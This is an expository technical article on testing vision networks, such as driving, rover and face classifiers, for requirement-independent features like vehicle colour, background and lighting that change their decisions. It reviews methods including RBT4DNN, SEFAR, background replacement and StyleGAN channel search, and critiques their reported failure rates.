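# Finding Unknown Visual Features That Change a Classifier's Decisions but Are Irrelevant to Its Requirement

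## What a requirement fixes and what it leaves free to vary

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a label, a set of boxes around objects, or a command to a vehicle. A requirement states what the model must return when the scene has certain properties. For example, a self-driving car must not accelerate if another vehicle is at most 10 meters ahead in the same lane. A network can meet this requirement on all its test images and still break it when a feature that isn't part of the requirement changes, such as the colour of the car ahead. Researchers in software testing and machine learning have developed several kinds of methods for finding such features when nobody has listed them in advance.

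Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) wrote the requirement in *RBT4DNN* to capture part of a Virginia traffic law against following another vehicle too closely. They deliberately made it weaker than the law. They take 10 meters to be shorter than any following distance the law would accept, and they require only that the car not accelerate, which is a weaker demand than braking. So a car that violates the requirement also violates the law, but a car that satisfies it may still be driving badly.

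Suppose the camera shows a red sedan 7 meters ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, on a suburban street under light cloud, with trees along the right side. The requirement depends only on the core features, which are whether a vehicle is present, how far away it is, in which direction, and in which lane. If the sedan were 30 meters away or in the next lane, the requirement would no longer apply. Everything else can vary. The vehicle could be a blue sedan or a truck, the trees could be office buildings, the lane markings could be worn, it could be raining, and the right answer would still be not to accelerate.

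A semantic feature is any property of a scene that a person can name. It is requirement-independent if it can vary without changing whether the requirement applies or which output the requirement demands. The same feature can be requirement-independent for one requirement but not for another. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. If a sedan replaces the bus, the rule no longer applies, so vehicle type is a core feature for that rule. Experts can disagree about harder cases.

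### From pixels to a decision

A classifier is a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives the image only as numbers, and a colour image of 900 by 256 pixels, the size that the driving network receives, consists of 691,200 numbers. The classifier uses them to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the decision is the class with the highest probability.

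A feature can change a classifier's logits without changing its decision, so a tester who records only decisions can miss the feature's effect. Suppose a rover's classifier gives "traffic cone" a logit of 2.0 and "pedestrian" 1.5, which makes the probabilities about 62% and 38%. Dimmer light lowers the cone's logit to 1.6. The probabilities are now about 52% and 48%, but the decision is still "traffic cone". If the cone's logit fell to 1.4, the decision would change to "pedestrian".

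The driving network outputs acceleration and steering angle as continuous numbers, so it is not strictly a classifier. Testers apply a threshold to get a yes-or-no decision, and the network passes if its acceleration is zero or less.

### The requirement and the robustness condition

The part of a requirement before the comma is its precondition and the part after it the postcondition. Write $N$ for the network, $x$ for an image, $\phi_x$ for the precondition and $\phi_y$ for the postcondition. The requirement is then

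$$\forall x \in X:\ \phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x))$$

where $X$ is the set of possible images. The arrow is the logician's "implies", so when the precondition is false the requirement holds whatever the network does. A car cannot violate this one on an empty road.

In the SEFAR work, Mozumder and colleagues build a robustness condition on top of it:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall f \in F_\phi:\ \big(\phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x))\big) \Rightarrow \big(\phi_x(\Delta(x,f)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))\big)$$

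Here $F_\phi$ is the set of requirement-independent features, and $\Delta(x,f)$ is the image after a change, called an edit, to feature $f$. The formula means that if the network meets the requirement on the original image, called the seed image, it must still meet it after any edit to a requirement-independent feature.

This condition allows some changes in the output. Under a stricter definition, $N(x) = N(\Delta(x,f))$, the output must be exactly the same before and after the change. For example, a network that brakes at 2 m/s² behind a red sedan and at 0.5 m/s² behind a blue one fails the strict test but passes the requirement-based one, because the car doesn't accelerate in either case. If it accelerates at 0.3 m/s² behind a teal sedan, it fails both. The blue sedan is still worth a tester's attention because the network's output already depends on colour there and is closer to accelerating.

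The condition also assumes that the edit changes $f$ without changing anything relevant to the requirement. If the edit that repaints the sedan also moves it from 7 to 12 meters away, the precondition is false and the network is allowed to accelerate. A tester who overlooks the change in distance will mistake that acceleration for a failure.

Someone has to decide what goes into $F_\phi$, often without a written requirement to work from. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues note that machine-learned components rarely come with clear requirements, and propose human perception as the standard. The network must cope with any image change that doesn't affect a person's recognition. They distinguish outputs that must stay the same from outputs that must change with the image. When a pedestrian moves to the left,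 the label should stay the same and the box around the pedestrian should move. In their demonstration, noise too faint for people to see made the object detector YOLO v4 label an ordinary sign as a traffic light. But they considered only changes with a mathematical definition, such as noise or rotation, and left for later work changes such as a pedestrian's clothes, which, like many semantic features, have no such definition.

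### Correlation in the data, dependence in the model

A spurious correlation is an association in the data between a label and a feature that does not define the label. A trained model has a spurious dependence, which many papers call a shortcut, when its output changes with a requirement-independent feature. A spurious correlation does not prove a spurious dependence, although people often treat it as proof.

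Suppose a training set has 200 images, 100 with a car close ahead and 100 with a car far ahead. The car is dark in 90 of the close images and pale in 90 of the far ones, so colour and label are strongly correlated. A network trained on these images might still learn to judge distance from the car's apparent size and its position on the road. Repainting the dark cars would then not change the network's output, so the output would not depend on colour despite the correlation.

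If the colours are instead balanced, with 50 dark and 50 pale cars in each group, colour no longer predicts anything. But if no image contains a teal car, the images also don't constrain the network's response to teal, and it may well accelerate towards a teal car as if the road were clear. Its decisions would then depend on colour even though the data contain no correlation that explains this. Inspecting the data can therefore suggest features to test, but measurements on the model are needed to establish whether its decisions depend on them.

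In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether a signal is spurious from whether a model relies on it. They call a signal spurious if it encodes the label but has no meaningful connection to how the task's data arise, such as a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray when the task is to estimate the patient's age. They leave that judgement to experts in the field. To measure a model's reliance on the tag, they take images that lack it and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it, add the tag, and calculate the share that switch to that class, which they call the spurious score. A model counts as spurious if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and class.

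Two early cases are often cited in this literature, usually in simplified form. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) presented a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. To see whether people would notice the flaw, the researchers had created it deliberately by training on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier at first and 3 did after seeing which parts of the images drove its answers. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reported that a network could identify the scanner model from a hip radiograph almost perfectly. It also reported that a fracture detector did no better than chance once the researchers removed the links between fracture and a set of patient and hospital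 variables. Later papers, including one by Adebayo and colleagues, cite this as a network relying on scanner type. But Badgeley and colleagues balanced the scanner together with many other variables, such as age, recent falls and the urgency of the order, so the scanner's own effect remains unclear.

### Features that nobody listed

"Previously unknown" here means only that a feature was absent from the list the testers began with. In the SEFAR experiments, the users listed black, green and blue as vehicle colours and left the list open. Analysing the failing images then revealed teal. Colour was already a listed feature, but a tester who checked only the three listed colours would have missed teal. Adebayo and colleagues use "unknown" in a similarly relative way, for a signal that is unknown to the person examining the model but known to the experimenters who put it there.

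Ordinary test accuracy is poor at exposing such features, mainly because developers usually draw the test images from the same source as the training images. In the example above, colour would then predict distance in the test set too, and a network that used only colour would score 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues measured this effect in text, using two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts. The second, trained without many of the features that do not generalise, such as telltale headers, scored 88.6%. On web pages about the same subjects, however, the second classifier did better, scoring 69.0% to the first's 57.3%.

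Rare features are also hard to notice. If one test image in 1,000 shows a teal car and the network fails on all such images, its accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The hip-fracture study shows how much depends on having the right list. Badgeley and colleagues scored their detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with a fracture above a random image without one, so that 0.5 is guessing. On the ordinary test set it reached 0.78. They then picked the fracture-free images so that these resembled the fracture images in more and more respects:

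| What the two groups of images had in common | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All recorded patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

Matching only on age and sex would have made the detector look sound. Another hip-fracture network, which Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian radiographs, had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching. That is good evidence that the network had learned something about fractures, but there were fewer recorded variables to match on, and matching cannot deliberately balance a variable that nobody recorded.

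### Hazards without a malfunction

A car can accelerate towards a teal sedan even when its camera works and its software runs as written. ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, deals with electrical and electronic faults, so it does not cover this case. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", does. It lists a lack of robustness to "diverse environmental conditions" among the causes of such hazards, and it specifically mentions systems that use machine learning.

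The standard calls the network's weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. Similarly, a dependence on vehicle colour is a functional insufficiency, and the teal sedan is its triggering condition. Not every spurious dependence is a hazard, though. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk apply to the vehicle as a whole, so a colour that makes the car brake only a little less may not matter.

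The standard sorts scenarios by whether the designers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety agency, explains this scheme based on the standard's 2019 predecessor. When engineers discover an unknown unsafe scenario, it becomes known but is still unsafe. They then change the system or restrict its use, and if that works, they count the scenario as known and safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this procedure in simulation, starting from scenes, such as room layouts, in which the navigation software violates a safety boundary.

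The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would ever find all the unknown unsafe scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring the manufacturer to demonstrate that the risk from the scenarios still unknown meets the acceptance criteria, so the manufacturer does not have to find them all. Finding hidden features helps to reduce that risk, but failing to find any does not by itself show that the risk is small.

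### The steps that the methods share

The methods differ in where they get their ideas and in how much access to the network they need. All of them, or the people who use them, have to get through the same four steps:

1. **Propose a feature.** The suggestion may come from a person, from a group of images on which the network fails, from the network's internal activations, or from another AI model.
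2. **Vary or isolate it.** A tester can edit the sedan's colour in a seed image, or collect existing images that differ in colour and are otherwise as alike as possible.
3. **Measure the output.** This can be the decision, a logit, or a continuous value such as acceleration.
4. **Judge its relevance.** Someone has to establish that the precondition still holds and that the required output is the same. If the edit turned a stopped school bus into a sedan, the network may have been right to change its answer.

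## Editing one feature at a time while the requirement still applies

To find out whether the colour of the car ahead matters, a tester needs images to which the requirement applies and copies of them in which only the colour differs. Mozumder and colleagues built RBT4DNN, which generates scenes that meet a precondition, and SEFAR, which edits such scenes one feature at a time.

### Generating scenes that meet the precondition

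RBT4DNN starts with a glossary of phrases, such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane", that are either true or false of something in an image. A precondition is a combination of these phrases. Mozumder and colleagues first label every training image with the phrases that are true of it. Their driving images come from the CARLA driving simulator, and a program works out the phrases from a scene graph, which records the vehicles, lanes and signals in the scene and their relative positions. For photographs of faces and animals, the researchers put a yes-or-no question about each phrase to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text.

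Next they pick the training images that satisfy one precondition and use them to fine-tune Flux, a general-purpose text-to-image generator. When they gave Flux only the text of the precondition, without fine-tuning, some cars drove the wrong way and the camera's vertical perspective shifted. The fine-tuned version can produce as many new scenes as the tester wants. The network under test processes each scene, and the postcondition serves as the test oracle, the rule that decides whether the network passed. Nobody has to label the new scenes, because the precondition should hold in all of them.

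Across 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and driving, separately trained classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images met the precondition, meaning the requirement still applied. For driving alone, the figure was 82.3%. But the images that don't meet the precondition can account for all of a requirement's failures. Requirement S3 is that the car must accelerate if its lane has a green light and there is no vehicle within 10 meters ahead in that lane. The network failed on about 11% of the generated scenes. All 30 of the failures the researchers examined showed a vehicle within 10 meters, so the requirement didn't apply to them. The fine-tuning images had included vehicles 16 to 25 meters ahead, and the generator had apparently not learned to distinguish those distances from ones under 10 meters. After the researchers removed those images and fine-tuned again, the network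 failed on only 1 scene in 1,000, and that scene also didn't meet the precondition.

RBT4DNN cannot identify the feature responsible for a failure. Every scene is new, so any two differ in the vehicle, road, trees and light at once. People can still look through the failures and guess. In one test, three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had to label any animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs as some kind of insect. When all three failed on the same image, their most common answers were "cardoon" and "daisy", and one such image showed a moth on a daisy, so a natural guess is that the flower caused the error. In another test, the researchers compared failures with passes and suspected that a classifier for eyeglasses depended on the wearer's gender. Both guesses are reasonable, but testing the first would require showing the classifiers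 the same moth without the flower.

### Feature trees with room for unlisted features

SEFAR makes that kind of change. It needs a requirement, a set of seed images on which the network already meets it, and a list of features that should not matter. The user writes the list as a forest of feature trees. These are some of the rules that Mozumder and colleagues used:

```
Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)
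VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
Weather = or(Dust Storm, Strong Winds, Sunglare)
Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
```

The name on the left is a broad feature, and the names in brackets make it more specific. With `xor`, at most one of the bracketed features can apply, since a vehicle can't be both a truck and a bus, while `or` allows any combination. The underscore is a placeholder for possibilities the user has not thought of, and it lets SEFAR report a feature that is missing from the list. The weather rule has no underscore, so SEFAR is limited to those three kinds of weather. A path through a tree, such as VehicleInFront:Color:Green, picks out one feature, and a user can combine two paths to describe a green truck.

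SEFAR does not check whether the listed features are irrelevant. The experts who write the trees must leave out anything the precondition mentions.

### From "vehicle in front" to teal

Suppose the requirement is not to accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead. In the first round, SEFAR works with the broadest features, which are the roots of the trees. In this example, the broadest feature is the whole vehicle in front. An image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, receives the seed image, an instruction to change only the vehicle, and a list of changes to avoid. ChatGPT writes the instruction and the list from a template. The editing model's output is partly random, so SEFAR can produce many different vehicles from one seed image.

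The network then processes each edited image. If the network still does not accelerate, SEFAR discards the image. If it does accelerate, SEFAR stores the seed and the edited image as a pair, and a VLM describes what changed between them. The first prompt covers the features the user listed one level down, in this case type and colour. Where the tree has an underscore, a second prompt covers any other difference. In the experiments, the researchers used the second prompt only below the root, because at the root the VLM tended to skip to fine details.

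The VLM may describe the same change in different words, so SEFAR groups descriptions with similar meanings. A language model converts each description into a list of 768 numbers, giving similar numbers to phrases with similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm then forms the groups. "Blue", "blue" and "Dark Blue" end up in one group. The groups that cover the most failing pairs become the features for the next round. SEFAR drops features that caused no failures, and the user can postpone those that caused few.

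In this example, the researchers analysed the failures for changes in both type and colour. The second round therefore went back to the original seeds and changed only the colour or only the type. Colour edits alone were enough to make the network accelerate, and the VLM's descriptions of those failures included green, blue and teal. SEFAR could pick up teal, the unlisted colour, only because the colour rule ends in an underscore. It then added teal to the tree as a separate feature to explore. The rounds continue until SEFAR reaches the ends of the trees, runs out of features or hits a limit the user has chosen.

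A method can also search for failures without naming any features. *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella) describes DeepTheia, which makes variations of an image with a generator and sorts them into groups using numbers taken from inside a neural network. In over 78% of cases, people found the images in one of its groups more alike than a random selection. But the groups have no names, so a person still has to work out what the failing images have in common. DeepTheia also relies on the text prompt, such as "a photo of pizza", to keep the label correct, and the close vehicles in the S3 scenes are a reason to be cautious about that.

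### Failure rates on roads, a campus and Mars

Mozumder and colleagues tested SEFAR on three networks: the driving network from RBT4DNN, an object detector that finds traffic cones and pedestrians in images from an experimental rover on a campus at NASA Ames, and a network that marks big rocks in images from NASA's Mars rovers. For each requirement and feature, they took 100 seed images that the network handled correctly and edited each one 10 times, for a total of 1,000 tests. Only the Mars seeds were all real photographs. The driving seeds came from RBT4DNN's fine-tuned generators, and the researchers built similar generators for the campus rover because its own images were too few and too alike.

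On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the precondition. The figure was 91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the campus rover and 99.7% for Mars. Trained classifiers made this judgement for the first two, and a VLM made it for Mars. An average of 16.3% of the tests failed. The rates for individual features varied widely:

| Requirement | What the edit changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| S1: don't accelerate with a vehicle close ahead | Vehicle colour to green | 39.7% |
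| | Vehicle colour to blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle type to truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle to a green truck | 25.5% |
| S3: accelerate at a green light with no vehicle close ahead | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| S5: don't steer left from the leftmost lane, outside intersections | Whole background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
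| | Sky light and building | 40.8% |
| S6: don't steer left with a vehicle close by in the lane to the left | Whole background | 85.6% |
| A1: detect big rocks on Mars | Weather to a dust storm | 2.4% |

Lighting and the traffic-light pole were not in the users' trees either. SEFAR found them by describing the failures that followed general changes to the natural and man-made parts of the background.

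The 16.3% average leaves out many of the cases in which the network did well. The researchers tried 12 combinations of a requirement and a feature tree. Editing the root feature caused no failures in six of them, and the researchers dropped five of those six from the results. The average across all 12 would be lower.

The sixth combination was the weather on Mars. When told only to change the weather, the editing model mostly produced strong winds, and the network passed every test. The network failed only when SEFAR requested a dust storm by name. The user had listed dust storms in advance, so this was a new finding about a known feature, and it rests on only about 24 failing images.

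### How much of this is caused by the named feature?

SEFAR counts an edited image as a failure if the output breaks the postcondition. The formal definition also requires the edited image to meet the precondition, but the algorithm assumes this without checking. The researchers checked separately and found that, on average, 6.6% of the edits missed the precondition. Even if the network had failed on every one of these, they would account for 6.6 of the 16.3 percentage points, leaving 9.7.

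The same calculation works for background edits under S3. The network failed 63.7% of these tests, and 15.7% of the edits did not meet the precondition. Even if every invalid edit produced a failure, 48% of the tests would be failures on scenes to which the requirement applied, so invalid edits explain at most a quarter of the failures. The network therefore seems to be sensitive to something about these backgrounds.

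That limit depends on the accuracy of the classifiers that judged the precondition, and S3 is the requirement for which RBT4DNN's sampled failures were all invalid. SEFAR takes its driving classifiers from that earlier work. If they fail to detect a car 9 meters ahead, they will pass an edited image that they should reject. Mozumder and colleagues think the classifiers are instead too strict, because the road and the objects around it had not changed in the rejected images they looked at. But they don't report how many images they looked at, and they mention that the green light is not clearly visible in some seeds, so a person could not confirm from those images that S3 applied even before the edit.

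The researchers do not discuss one pattern in the background results. Background edits caused failures when the car had to accelerate (S3) or avoid steering left (S5 and S6), but none when it had to avoid accelerating (S1), slow down for a red or yellow light (S2) or avoid steering right (S4 and S7). One would expect these results if almost any background edit made the network slow down and steer a little to the left, whatever the new background contained. The steering rules also have a threshold at zero, so on a straight road a very small shift is enough to break them. A general reaction of this kind would still be a weakness in the network, but a different one from a dependence on trees or buildings.

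The failure rates for narrower edits are consistent with this interpretation. Under S5, changing the whole background caused failures in 90.3% of tests, while changing only the lighting or only the traffic-light pole caused failures in 29.1% and 26.7%. Most other specific features caused few failures. The highest failure rates in the study therefore came from the edits whose effects are hardest to explain. Those failures could come from several features acting together, or from how much of the image the editing model redrew. The pole edit has another problem, because traffic lights usually stand at intersections and S5 applies only outside them.

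A tester could separate these explanations with a placebo edit, in which the same model redraws the same part of the image without changing the suspected feature. Mozumder and colleagues do not report any. Placebo edits would be particularly useful here because every seed was an image that the network had passed, so any disturbance could only add failures. If some seeds were close to the threshold, even a placebo edit would push a few of them over it.

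### Why "blue" was common among the failures

According to the researchers, the group of descriptions for "blue" covered 69% of the image pairs, but when SEFAR deliberately painted vehicles blue, the network failed only 11.3% of the time. The first figure is the share of failures that involve blue, and the second is the share of blue vehicles that lead to failure.

A feature can account for most of the failures without being the most likely to cause one. Suppose the editing model, with no particular colour in its instructions, paints 600 of 1,000 vehicles blue, 75 green and the rest in colours that never cause a failure. At the measured rates, about 68 of the blue vehicles and 30 of the green ones would make the network accelerate. Blue would rank first, with 69% of the failures, because the editing model used it so often, even though a green vehicle is more than three times as likely to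 cause a failure.

Comparing failures with passes would reveal this, because blue would be common among the passes too. The introduction to the SEFAR paper mentions analysing both, but the algorithm keeps only the failing pairs. The later rounds partly make up for it. Once SEFAR edits blue and green separately, it measures how often each colour leads to failure, which is the number a tester needs. The risk is greater for a feature that is rare but dangerous. It may never form one of the largest groups, so SEFAR may never get around to testing it. (SEFAR does keep the images from the smaller groups, so a person can go through them later.)

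The comparison between green and blue is the best evidence in the study. Both edits repaint the same vehicle, so each acts as a rough placebo for the other, and repainting in itself is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 percentage points. The failures also go against the general pattern for backgrounds, since here the network speeds up. Blue's effect is less certain, because a placebo repaint might also cause failures in 11% of tests. Teal's effect is even less certain, because teal appeared among the failures but the researchers give no failure rate for teal edits. They also don't test why green has such a strong effect. A driving network learns to accelerate at green lights, so it might be reacting to a patch of green in the middle of the road, but that is only a guess.

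### Do features have more effect in combination?

Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the network's vulnerability, and they point to the lighting and the traffic-light pole, which together caused failures in 51.3% of tests. That is well above either rate alone, but two unrelated causes would also produce more failures together than separately. If the lighting and the pole acted independently, the expected rate would be

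$$1 - (1 - 0.291)(1 - 0.267) \approx 0.48$$

The measured rate is about 3 points higher. Each figure comes from 1,000 tests, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 2 points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because ten edits of the same seed are not independent tests. So there is no clear sign of amplification. The researchers do not give the separate rates needed to do this calculation for sky light and buildings, which reached 40.8% together.

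The green truck result contradicts amplification. If green and truck had independent effects, the failure rate would be about 46%, but it was 25.5%, lower than for green alone. Green may matter less on a truck than on the vehicles in the seed images, or the editing model may paint trucks a different shade. Either way, the effect of a colour seems to depend on the object it is painted on, which a single failure rate for "green" does not capture.

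### Checking the edit itself

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a way to check for unwanted changes directly. A detector first marks the region that the edit should affect, and the edit passes only if the image has changed enough inside that region and very little outside it. In SEFAR, a check like this would reject a repainted sedan if the lane markings had also changed. It would not catch an unwanted change inside the region, such as a smaller sedan that looks further away.

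Even an edit in the right place can leave traces that a network reacts to. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests where an image model painted new objects into street scenes. The objects were often brighter than their surroundings, and the researchers suspected that the brightness alone was causing detections, so they reduced it. They also found many detections when the inserted patch contained only noise, so they suspected that the detector was reacting to the patch's edges, regardless of its content.

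### Replacing the whole background

Some researchers avoid generative editing by cutting out the object and pasting it onto a different photograph, which leaves the object unchanged apart from some blending or rescaling. Liao and Chen, in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, chose this approach because a generator sometimes added a fish to a sea or an insect to a flower. Fish and insects were both among the nine classes that their models had to recognise. They used 20,000 background scenes that contained none of these classes.

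Liao and Chen also had to decide which backgrounds to use. Random backgrounds gave varied tests, but results for the same model could differ between runs. Backgrounds close to the original gave consistent results but covered very little. So they started with what was already in the image, such as sky and trees, and then added things that often appear alongside them in other photographs, such as field roads and water. They chose 32 backgrounds per image in this way.

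Liao and Chen trained 250 models, plotted how each one's outputs varied across backgrounds, and had three machine-learning practitioners judge from the plots whether the model was invariant to the background. Four of the models had the same accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy, but the practitioners passed one, called one borderline and failed the other two. An average failure rate, like those in the SEFAR results, can therefore hide large differences in behaviour. The practitioners' judgements were not very stable, though. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 when the backgrounds were random. The practitioners also judged invariance to backgrounds in general, so the tester still doesn't know which feature of a background caused the trouble.

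Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, asked how recognition changes as an object fits its background less and less well. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted objects from 918 classes onto a selection of 260 of these backgrounds, which gave 953,862 test images. Their measure of fit compares the new object with the one that was originally there. A classifier's last layer holds a list of numbers $u_i$ for each class $i$, and the distance between two classes is

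$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

which is small when the classifier represents the classes in similar ways. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after putting them on a common scale, and ranked the classes by their distance from each background's original object. All 35 models that they tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Between the closest and the most distant objects, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

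This design handles editing traces better than a comparison between original and edited images does, because both the close and the distant objects are cut-outs on a filled-in background and so both carry traces of pasting. Bersch and colleagues also measured 18 properties of the pasted objects, such as size and position, and found that none varied much with distance. When they allowed for differences in placement, in the difficulty of the backgrounds and in how hard the cut-outs were to recognise, the average fall shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so these differences accounted for roughly a third of it. In a separate sample, allowing for jumps in brightness and colour at the objects' edges made almost no difference.

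The remaining fall is good evidence that the models use the background, but weaker evidence of why they do. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the meanings of words instead, the steady decline disappeared. On a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with roads, rooms and other human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less fitting. They also note that they can't fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a purely visual clash between a particular object and a particular scene.

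A smaller experiment with a seal detector shows why that distinction matters. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes pasting each of 44 seals into 15 environments. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 images (6.4%). It rarely missed seals in offices and cities, where seals don't live. On beaches it missed 14 of the 44 (31.8%), a third of all its misses. Rocky and wintry scenes had the next most misses. The researchers attribute these misses to sand, rocks and snow sometimes hiding the seal's features. If they are right, the detector had not learned to expect seals in certain places, and a person looking at the same images might have missed some of the same seals.

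## Searching the controls of an image generator

SEFAR could find an unlisted colour such as teal, but it needed a starting list of features. Some image generators have thousands of internal settings, and many of these each change one visible property of the image, which nobody chose in advance. A tester can change the settings one at a time, record the classifier's output, and afterwards look at what changed in the image.

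### From random numbers to a face

StyleGAN is an image generator that researchers train on photographs of one kind, such as faces or cars. The photographs don't need labels. During training, a second network learns to tell StyleGAN's images from real photographs, and StyleGAN learns to produce images that the second network can't tell from real ones.

To make an image, StyleGAN starts with a list of random numbers, which a small network converts into 512 new numbers. Each layer of the generator calculates its own settings, called latent channels, as weighted sums of those 512. A layer works on a stack of grids called feature maps, and most channels control how strongly one feature map contributes to the image. The early layers set broad properties such as pose and shape, and the later ones add texture and lighting. A StyleGAN2 model that produces 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 9,088 channels.

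In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how neatly these numbers correspond to visible properties. They generated 500,000 faces and used 40 existing classifiers to label them for attributes such as grey hair and smiling. They then scored each set of numbers from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each number affects at most one attribute. The random starting numbers scored 0.31, the 512 intermediate numbers 0.54 and the channels 0.75. For example, separate channels controlled how much of the ear showed, its shape and whether it had an earring.

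Searching the generator's channels can reveal features that nobody named in advance. Suppose that raising one channel increases an age classifier's logit for "old" from 1.0 to 2.5. The tester then knows that the channel affects the classifier, and can compare the two pictures to see that an earring has appeared. To find this feature by instructing an editing model, the tester would have had to think of earrings first.

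### StylEx: a generator trained to match one classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced this kind of search with StylEx, a system developed at Google. An ordinary StyleGAN might not draw the details that a classifier depends on. If it were trained on photographs of retinas, for example, it might leave out the small signs of disease. The Google team therefore built the classifier into the generator's training.

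An encoder turns a real photograph $x$ into a list of numbers, and the generator uses these numbers, together with the classifier's output for $x$, to draw a copy $x'$. The training minimises a sum of four penalties:

$$L = L_{adv} + L_{reg} + L_{rec} + L_{cls}, \qquad L_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

The first penalty is for unrealistic images, the second is a standard term that keeps the generator's response to its settings regular, and the third is for differences between the photograph and the copy. The last penalty, which is new, measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the copy, $C(x')$, are from those for the photograph, $C(x)$. If the classifier labels the copy of a diseased retina as healthy, training adjusts the generator.

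AttFind searches for channels that push images towards a chosen class. It takes images that the classifier assigns to another class, raises and lowers each channel in every image, and records the change in the chosen class's logit. It selects the channel with the largest average effect, removes the images on which that channel had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest, so that the next channel is selected for its effect on different images.

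AttFind ignores a channel if increasing it and decreasing it both raise the logit, because the developers considered such a channel inconsistent. This rule could make AttFind miss some real dependences. If a classifier tended to call leaves sick whenever the photograph was unusually dark or bright, changing the brightness channel in either direction would raise the "sick" logit, and AttFind would drop the channel.

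To see whether the channels on the list were enough to account for the decisions, the team took 1,000 images per classifier and moved up to ten channels in each. They repeated the test with an ordinary StyleGAN that had no contact with the classifier:

| Classifier | Decisions changed, ordinary generator | Decisions changed, StylEx generator |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
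| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The special training had almost no effect on the results for faces but a large one for retinas, because the ordinary generator produced images of only healthy eyes. The figures for cats and dogs were low because the two animals look different in many ways, and with 40 channels the figure rose to 94%.

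People could usually recognise what a channel did. Participants saw a channel's effect on two faces, animals or leaves and then had to pick out the same effect from two new examples. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. When asked to describe the top channel for perceived age, every participant used the word "glasses".

This is good evidence that the channels have visible effects, but it doesn't prove that those effects change the classifier's output. The classifier penalty is low for any copy that produces the right output, even if it does so through a faint pattern that people can't see. A channel could therefore add both a pair of glasses and such a pattern, and the study with people would not detect the pattern.

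StylEx also does not try to separate core features from irrelevant ones. Its list for cats and dogs includes the shape of the pupils, which differs between the animals, and whether the mouth is open, which can change from one moment to the next. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, stress that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". A person has to decide which features on the list the classifier should ignore.

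### Detect: screening, pushing and sorting the channels

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes Detect, a system that searches StyleGAN's channels for features that influence the classifier, then uses a VLM to sort them into relevant and spurious. Its generator is a published StyleGAN2 model adapted with a few thousand images from the classifier's own field. Because the generator isn't trained with the classifier, it can serve several classifiers. The StylEx results suggest that training the generator without the classifier is safe for faces but risky for subjects such as retinas.

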